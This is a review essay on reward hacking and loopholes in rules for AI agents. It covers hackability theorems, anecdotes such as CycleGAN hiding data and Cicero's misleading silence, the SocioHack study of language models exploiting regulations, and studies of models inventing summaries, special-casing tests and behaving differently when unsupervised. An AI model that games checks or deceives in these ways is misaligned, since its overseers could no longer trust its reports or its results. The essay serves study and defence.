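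But even that reward becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of reward functions are generally hackable. When an agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function ranks all policies equally. The same is true of any set that contains some policy together with all the policies that differ from it only slightly. The policies that earn close to the maximum reward form such a set, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

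The theorem is about rewards, but much of it carries over to rules:

- A violation budget above zero usually leaves a set of policies with volume, so the theorem applies within the budget.
- A shield that replaces unsafe actions creates a new decision process, and the theorem applies to that process as well.
- A reward for satisfying a formula is an ordinary reward function once the agent's state includes the automaton's. Unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would, or ranks them all equally, some policy scores better on compliance and is worse.

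A hackable reward need not cause harm, because "hackable" means only that such a pair of policies exists. The reward for cleaning the attic does no harm if the robot has time for all three rooms and no reason to skip any. A constraint can also rule out the policies that make a reward dangerous, and Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to simply maximising a reward.

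The result also changes if a constraint limits the agent to a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is a non-constant reward function that is simpler to satisfy than the true one in some respect and never conflicts with it. The theorem doesn't make this function easy for the designer to find.

If the cleaning robot can't choose at random, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of plans, though it treats as equal some plans that the owner would rank differently.

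### Whether stronger agents find more loopholes

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Dharna and colleagues describe a matching case from 2024, in which Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate.

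But the agent had never gone down to find the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mould and ate it, which made it hallucinate. Every monster then seemed to change shape at each step. When a neighbouring monster took the Oracle's shape, the program that checked for success recorded one. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their method explored the game more thoroughly. (The checker's mistake was a wrong label, like the pale mud that a camera takes for tile.)

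Greater skill can also make an agent less likely to exploit a loophole. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from models that had learned from videos of people playing. A glitch sometimes gave the player an item that the player hadn't crafted. The agent got the reward for the item but couldn't use the item to make anything else. An agent that started from a broad range of videos exploited the glitch and failed to learn even the steps toward a pickaxe. An agent that started from videos of the first few minutes of play didn't exploit it, probably because it already knew how to make basic tools, which led to larger rewards later.

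A stronger optimizer searches more options, but it settles on a loophole only if the loophole yields more reward than the intended behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately used flawed rewards in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five.

### Constraints met only in letter

Most of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected concern flawed rewards or faulty simulators. In a few, the system met an explicit constraint without serving the constraint's purpose.

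An even clearer case appears in an earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues cite for comparison. In a 2001 study of evolving computer programs, Wilke and colleagues wanted to block any mutation that made a program copy itself faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves in response to inputs that appeared only in the test. This meets all three conditions for a loophole, because the mutants passed the test, defeated its purpose and spread faster as a result.

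In 2017, Chu and colleagues studied CycleGAN, a system that turns aerial photographs into maps and back. Its training required the final photograph to match the original. A simple map doesn't contain enough detail for that, so the system hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. It could then restore the black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. The requirement was partly to blame, since the system couldn't have fully met it without hiding detail in the map.

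Bird and Layzell (2002) used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They withheld capacitors, the parts that usually set the rhythm, to force evolution to find another way of keeping time. Evolution produced a radio instead, which amplified signals from nearby computers. The radio scored almost perfectly because the scoring program checked the output over only two milliseconds, and the signals were stable for that long.

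The fourth case is less clear. Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its designers made its messages match its plans. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, Cicero often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. Afterwards it sometimes apologised for not seeing the player's message in time.

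Silence complied with the honesty constraint and still misled the other player. But Zijlstra explains that the designers had built a separate filter that rejected honest messages if they would hurt Cicero's position, so the silence may have come from the two filters working together rather than from anything Cicero learned. If honesty was meant to cover excuses as well as plans, the apology was not a loophole either, because it was false.

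### What a collection of anecdotes can't show

These cases prove that systems can satisfy a constraint and defeat its purpose, but they don't show how often this happens. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising, and researchers rarely write up a rule that worked as expected. Nobody has counted the projects that the 26 anecdotes came from, so the rate of surprises could be one in ten if there were 260 projects, or one in a thousand if there were 26,000.

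For the same reason, the collection can't show which kinds of rule are hardest to exploit. It has no record of systems that searched for a loophole and found none. Two of the four cases above also involve artificial evolution, and CycleGAN learned to translate images, so the cases are weak evidence about reinforcement learning agents in particular. Designers can still use them to decide what to test for.

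### Closing the environment

The argument assumes that the designer's intent depends on features that the rules leave out, which needn't be true in a closed environment. The delivery robot's floor has eight cells, so without the laptop a designer could list every route worth considering. The designer would then notice the route that crosses the mat before the mud and fix the rule before training. The rules of Go also cover every position that can occur on the board, so AlphaGo could win only by playing Go well.

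It is hard to know that an environment is closed, because people can write every line of a simulator without knowing everything it allows. In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls at a certain angle so that the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

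Agents in a StarCraft II experiment were supposed to learn to fight small battles, but they learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought well enough to earn them the reward.

To write rules that cover every situation, a designer has to check everything that can happen, which is practical for small grids but not for detailed simulators. In a real workplace, the designer would also have to keep out visitors, weather and stray laptops, and many designers use learning agents precisely because they can't do that.

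### Permitting instead of prohibiting

A list of prohibitions allows everything it doesn't mention. A list of permitted actions can be finite and still cover every unforeseen case, because it forbids any action that isn't on it.

A tokamak is a machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. In work that Degrave and colleagues published in 2022, a reinforcement learning agent kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No human engineer would have used those coils that way, so nobody had thought to prohibit it. The team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and it controlled the plasma without the strain.

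The engineers made that change only after seeing the problem. They might have avoided it if they had started with a short list of coils and added others one at a time.

A list of permitted actions fails safely only if doing nothing is safe. A self-driving car limited to listed manoeuvres would stay in the path of a fire engine if "drive onto the pavement" weren't on the list. Each omission also makes the agent less useful, so designers will face pressure to lengthen the list.

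Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful plan. An agent with ten permitted actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps, so a designer can check every action but not every sequence. Bird and Layzell's circuit used only the parts they had supplied. The problem arose from how those parts interacted with radio waves in the room, which nobody had anticipated.

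### Leaving the gaps to a judge

Contracts work despite their gaps because courts fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and custom supply implied terms, such as the understanding that peas should be edible. A designer could similarly add a broad standard, such as "take reasonable care of other people's property", and let a judge apply it to things the standard doesn't name, such as laptops, coats and cats.

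But a judge usually decides after the event, when the laptop is already broken. Human judgment is also too slow for most training. Some of Bacchiani's agents practised for two million runs, and a person who spent one minute judging each run would need nearly 17 years of full-time work.

A language model can judge much faster, but the agent may then learn to exploit the judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Pourcel and colleagues in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another decided which skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second model repeated those claims. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

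In another project, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. Many of the prompts they found instead caused the judge, the model that scored the responses, to classify safe responses as unsafe. A judge that compared responses with each other instead of scoring them was harder to fool. Both repairs made the judge more reliable, but only against the trick the researchers had already seen.

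A broad standard such as "reasonable care" also lacks much of the appeal of an explicit rule such as "never enter mud", which a program can check the same way every time and a designer can prove things about in advance.

### Protecting what nobody listed

Another remedy, considered by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is to require the agent to leave every unmentioned feature as it found it. Any gain in a suitable reward is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. If the library starts with three hours for each job, the agent leaves the plan alone, and the plan's value stays at 5.20.

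This preserves bad starting points as well as good ones. If the library starts with one hour for each job and six free hours, the agent gives all six to loans and stops at 4.65. The agent also has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to achieve.

In their model, a designer can do better by regularly changing what the agent optimizes. At each update, the agent may adjust only two jobs, the one where extra time would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and its reward is their true combined value. Suppose the agent starts with seven hours of loans, one hour of shelving, and one hour of helping readers. It would first split eight hours evenly between loans and shelving, raising the value to 5.00. It would then balance loans against helping readers, raising the value to 5.16. Further updates would bring the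 value closer to 5.20.

Neth objects that this requires the designer to know how much every feature matters at every moment. Someone who could measure that would hardly need a simplified reward. Rule-writers usually wait for a problem to appear and then patch the rule, but this raises other difficulties when the agent keeps training.

### Optimizing less

An agent can't exploit a loophole it never finds. The library's agent does the most good under the shelving rule if it stops after using the free hours, before it takes the readers' hour. Neth suggests a similar strategy, in which people stop optimizing as soon as things get worse and then look for a better measure.

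This only works if people can tell when things are getting worse. Neth points out that harm may take time to appear and may have other causes. If readers stop visiting the library months after the schedule changes, the librarian may blame the weather or the internet.

A quantilizer, another alternative Skalse and colleagues mention, doesn't need such a warning because it chooses at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a loophole, and the agent picks at random from the top tenth of plans. Even if every exploiting plan is in that top tenth, the agent will choose one only 1% of the time.

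The same restraint makes the agent less likely to choose an exceptionally good plan. If AlphaGo had picked at random from the better half of the moves that human experts tend to play, it would hardly ever have played Move 37.

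## Regulations patched while a language model keeps training

A rule-writer who finds a loophole usually adds a new rule, or patch, to close it. If the agent keeps training under the patched rules, it may find another loophole. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, by Liu and colleagues, studies this cycle by training language models on regulations in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration.

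Because these rules are written regulations rather than logic formulas, an automaton can't check them. Other language models judge whether a plan complies and what it would achieve. The rules are closer to those people live under, but relying on these judgments makes the measurements less exact than those from experiments on small grids.

### Rebuilding a regulation without its patches

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated environments, which they call SocioHack. They come in three sets:

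- **Historical (32).** These are real regulations whose loopholes people found and regulators later closed. The researchers removed the later patches and kept them as an answer key. One example is a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares.
- **Synthetic (20).** A language model wrote these around planted loopholes, using a human-written example, and people checked and refined them.
- **Fictional (20).** These move the synthetic environments to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, and keep the same rules and loopholes underneath.

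The removed patches also serve as evidence of intent, though a regulator may amend a rule after a change of mind.

The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights are public. It reads the regulation, the scoring rules and any patches so far, then writes a plan in ordinary language. In an environment about air fares, for example, a traveller earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator:

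1. It matches the plan to actions on a fixed list.
2. It estimates what those actions would lead to, using written rules about cause and effect.
3. It adds up the points.

The model being trained has no access to the list of actions or the rules about their effects, so it can't simply try one combination after another.

### From score to reward, and from loophole to patch

In each round, the model writes six plans. A plan that breaks a patch, or that the simulator can't read, gets a reward of 0. Every other plan gets

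R = η + q

Here η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. The second term, q, is the plan's rank among the round's valid plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the best score so far is 100, and the ranks are spaced evenly:

| Plan | Score | η | q | Reward | Difference from average |
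|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (breaks a patch) | 300 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.92 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| C | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| D | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.08 |
| E | 95 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.33 |
| F | 120 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | +1.08 |

Plan A has the highest score but the lowest reward, because patches take strict priority over points. Plan F would still get a reward of 2 if it had scored 12,000, because only its rank and the record matter. The extra half point for a new record encourages the model to keep looking for better strategies, perhaps more strongly than an ordinary reward would.

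After each round, Gemini writes a patch for every successful loophole and adds it to the next prompt. A standard run has ten rounds, or 60 plans.

### How much training added

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. One-pass sampling generates all 60 plans at once, without any new patches. Repeated prompting adds patches after each round, as training does. Evolutionary search uses a language model to combine and alter high-scoring plans.

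In the table, recall is the share of patches in the answer key for which at least one plan exploited the loophole. Precision is the share of plans that matched a patch in the key.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
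| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical set, reinforcement learning led on both measures, although nobody had told the model to look for loopholes. Repeated prompting is the most informative comparison for patching, because the model was shown a growing list of patches under both methods. Compared with repeated prompting, training added 18 points of recall on the historical set, 5.5 on the synthetic set and 1.2 on the fictional one.

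Training's lead over one-pass sampling is smaller. The key for the air-fare regulation has ten patches. If the other keys do too, training found the loopholes behind about 6.1 patches per regulation, compared with 5.4 for one-pass sampling. Much of this lead was present from the start. The first strategy found covered 44.4% of the patches with training and 33.8% with one-pass sampling, and a first strategy usually comes early in a run, when training has changed the model little.

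So the untrained model could already find many of these loopholes. This fits *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it, and found that the stronger models could exploit the ambiguity without further training. A plan that a model would have written without training shows that a regulation has a gap, but it doesn't meet the selection condition for a loophole, which requires that optimization favoured the plan.

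Memory may also explain part of the historical result, since the loopholes are public and Qwen may have read about them. Memory is less likely to help on the synthetic and fictional sets, and reinforcement learning did not have the highest recall on either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted loopholes, which leave little to find once a method has discovered them. That could explain a tie, but not why one-pass sampling beat training by 8.5 points on the fictional set.

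A transfer test provides better evidence that training teaches something general. Models trained only on the historical set found more planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted sets. The best saved version led by over 15 points on both planted sets, which would also put it ahead of one-pass sampling. But choosing the best version after seeing the test results overstates its performance. Four other open-weight models also found loopholes after the same training, with recall between 46% and 52% on the historical set.

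### A language model as simulator and judge

Recall and precision depend on Gemini's classification of whether a plan exploits the loophole a patch was meant to close. Two annotators labelled 100 pairs, each made up of a plan and a patch, and agreed on 83. A third annotator settled the rest, and Gemini matched the final label on 93 of the 100 pairs.

In three of its seven errors, it credited plans that only did what the patch required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, it missed real loopholes. Broad plans are also a problem, because a long list of ideas can match many patches and is easier to write than a workable scheme. One air-fare plan combined so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten patches by itself.

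Human annotators also checked how the simulator turned 64 plans into actions. They accepted its readings in 89.8% of individual judgments. Both annotators accepted the reading for 74% of the 46 plans where the simulator had recorded any action. Neither check tested whether the predicted consequences would occur in real life.

Training could also have taught Qwen to exploit the simulator instead of the regulations. To test this, the researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and it tended to pick whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that Qwen was not exploiting the simulator, but the evidence is weak because a model can learn to produce high-scoring plans without being able to identify them.

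Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. They acknowledge that the answer key omits loopholes nobody has noticed, and that they tested no closed frontier models or agents that use tools. On the fictional set, 32.6% of the distinct strategies from training matched no patch. Because the key is incomplete, these could be new loopholes or bad ideas. A language-model judge rated the feasibility of the fictional set's strategies at an average of 1.86 out of 4.

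### The drug-patent case

The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 governs how cheap generic copies of drugs reach the US market. When a generic manufacturer applies for approval, the company that holds the patent can sue, normally delaying approval for up to 30 months. The delay gives the courts time to settle a real dispute. But a company could list more patents to start further 30-month delays.

Congress closed this loophole in 2003 by allowing only one such delay per generic application. Companies also paid generic manufacturers to settle lawsuits and stay out of the market for a while. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that these payments could break competition law. Bills to restrict other tactics, such as moving patients to a slightly changed drug before the old patent expires, had not become law by 2026.

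In SocioHack, the first patch from training stopped the repeated delays. The next ones limited settlements and payments for staying out of the market. Later patches restricted lawsuits, drugs with only slight changes, and exclusive rights that companies extend through new formulations. The patches followed the order of the actual reforms, then matched measures that legislators had only proposed.

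The match is striking, but it doesn't show that training reproduced the legal history independently. Three stages would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Gemini, which wrote the patches, had probably been trained on text about the 2003 law, so a patch could resemble that law more closely than the plan that prompted it did. Liu and colleagues call the ordering a tendency, since the training optimizes for reward without regard to dates.

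### Penalties and training defences

The scoring rules contain penalties as well as gains. In a social-media environment, for example, a plan might lose 10 points if the platform removes a post and 100 if it suspends the account. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and trained again on the 32 historical regulations. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole, but recall stayed roughly the same.

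The rewards make this result less surprising, because a larger penalty lowers the scores only of plans that trigger it, and a good loophole doesn't. Suppose one plan earns 120 points and triggers no penalty, while another earns 150 and gets the account suspended. With the normal penalty of 100 points, the second plan scores 50. With a penalty 20 times as large, it scores −1,850. The first plan scores 120 and ranks higher in both cases.

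The researchers also tried to limit the search itself, using three historical regulations with ten patches each. Ordinary training had a recall of 0.70, or 21 of the 30 patches. The best defence made the model's choice of words less random and reduced recall to 0.57, or 17 patches, though the drop may be partly due to chance. On the insider-trading rule, recall varied between 0.3 and 0.6 with no clear pattern as randomness increased.

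Other defences kept the model close to its original version, rewarded varied wording, or erased every three rounds what it had learned. None reduced average recall below 0.63. Recall was still 0.67 with the periodic erasure, which again suggests that the model needed little accumulated training to make most of its discoveries.

Asking the model to criticise its own plans didn't solve the problem either, because it flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. It did well when a plan mentioned legal or ethical issues but badly when the loophole lay in an ambiguous procedure. Similarly, models often refused a blunt request to "hack this system" but almost never refused to maximise a score under the same regulations. A stronger, separate reviewer might catch more. Liu and colleagues did not test human review or monitoring after deployment.

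### A hundred rounds of patching

Patching might eventually leave nothing to exploit if each patch closed a loophole permanently. To test this, the researchers extended training on five regulations from 10 rounds to 100.

| Regulation | Distinct loopholes | Patches | Step with the best score | Plans passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Air fares | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
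| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The scores settled, peaking within the first half of each run and usually much earlier, but the number of loopholes kept growing until the end. Later plans often scored poorly but used the same underlying trick as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches better. The drug-patent and credit-card runs both followed this pattern.

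Whether patching converges therefore depends on what is measured. Dozens of patches may also have blocked ordinary, honest plans, even though the zeros in the last column look like success. To rule this out, someone would have to submit plans that the regulation should allow and count how many passed.

The patches restrict plans written in words, and a model can describe the same combination of actions in countless ways. A new description may get past a patch even though the actions and their effects haven't changed. Patching would eventually end if every patch permanently removed at least one combination, because the simulator recognises a fixed list of actions, and a list of ten has only 1,023 possible combinations.

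Continued training seems to matter most when patches keep removing the current best strategy. Repeatedly prompting a model with fixed weights found fewer historical loopholes than one-pass sampling, so the patches may have steered the model away from some of them. When the model kept training, similar patching made it write some strategies more often than it otherwise would have.

### Patching the score or the mechanism

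Liu and colleagues found that many of Gemini's patches restricted the visible sources of points but left the exploit's mechanism intact. Their example environment for the synthetic set illustrates this with schools that improve their graduation rates by persuading weak students to leave.

Suppose a school enrols 100 students, of whom 70 will graduate. Its true rate is 70%. If it persuades 20 of the other students to leave, it can report 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Three patches would have very different effects:

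- **Limit the reported figure.** "No school may report a rise of more than ten points in a year." The school persuades 12 students to leave this year and reports 79.5%, then 20 next year and reports 87.5%.
- **Ban one method.** "No student may transfer in the final year." The school persuades the same students to leave a year earlier.
- **Remove the gain.** "Count every student who enrolled, including those who left." The rate is now 70% however many students leave.

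The third patch works however the school persuades students to leave, because it changes what the reported rate depends on. The school could still turn weak students away at admission or make graduation easier, but those are different mechanisms that need their own patches.

The 2003 drug-patent reform also addressed a mechanism, since companies gained nothing from trying to start a second delay once the law stopped granting one. It did not address payments to competitors. A broader patch could let every generic onto the market after 30 months, regardless of lawsuits or agreements. That would stop both tactics but also prevent companies from enforcing valid patents. The scope of a patch on the mechanism therefore needs as much care as the scope of the original rule.

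A regulator can tell which kind of patch it has written by measuring the harm separately from the score. For the schools, that means tracking how many enrolled students graduate. For drug patents, it could mean tracking how long patients wait for a generic. If the score falls after a patch but the harm doesn't, the patch has changed only the reported figures.

### Testing a regulation before it takes effect

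Regulators could use the same search to test a draft regulation before it takes effect. They could train a model against the draft, have experts examine the resulting plans, and fix any gaps the experts confirm. Liu and colleagues suggest this use, noting that the historical patches often came only after people had exploited the original rules. They describe the model's output as hypotheses for experts to check, not legal advice.

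One-pass sampling would be a sensible first step, because it is much simpler and found over half of the historical patches. Regulators could then use training to look for what sampling missed. They should not expect the 90.85% precision to carry over to a new draft, because that figure relies on a list of known patches. For a new rule, experts would have to judge every proposed loophole, and they couldn't tell from the results how many remained undiscovered.

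Regulators could also repeat the search after each amendment and set some plans aside to test the new wording. Including legitimate plans in the test would show whether a patch was too broad.

### Telling agents what not to exploit

SocioHack trained a model with prohibitions in its prompt. Two other studies help separate the effect of training from the effect of the instructions.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. The model had information that the automatic check covered only the answer's format, so it could pass by inventing the missing summary. In another, the model could reach its sales target by recording an invalid sale.

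The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits during training or a general style of reasoning that led to them.

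The researchers then added an explicit prohibition for each setting, such as an instruction not to write code that treats a test case specially. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings.

Inventing a summary may exploit a gap in the check, but writing special code for a test case after an instruction not to is a violation. The failures that remained after these prohibitions were therefore mostly not loopholes in the new rules, although some programs may have passed the faulty test in a way that the instruction didn't cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

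Giving a model an acceptable way out can also help. When the instructions allowed models to skip an impossible task, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The same approach worked less well for coding.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, instead withheld the rules. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text and gave the models only the grid, their identity in it and the available actions. In the boat race, a model earns points for crossing arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. In the absent-supervisor problem, a model is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present.

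They trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. After training, the largest model scored about 40 on visible reward and 25 on the hidden measure of good behaviour in the absent-supervisor problem. In the boat race, the two larger models scored about 22 on visible reward and about 0 on the hidden measure, because they moved back and forth over one arrow tile. Before training, all the models had scored close to the minimum, with no comparable gap between the two measures.

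Training therefore improved the visible reward more than hidden performance, which didn't always get worse in absolute terms. The models settled on a high-reward trick before they had tried the intended behaviour. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving credit to individual steps and showing the model more of its own history didn't help either. In SocioHack, by contrast, each patch removed a successful strategy and forced the model to look for another.

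Instructions also helped a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, before any such training. When Çağatan and Zhao told it that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told the goal, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether stating the goal would still help after further training on the visible reward. Bacchiani's much simpler agents learned to behave well in the absent-supervisor problem, but their shaped reward depended on following the rule.

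Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wrote the prohibitions in their tests already knowing which exploit each setting contained. They expect weaker effects in real use, where a designer would have to write the instruction without knowing what the model might try.
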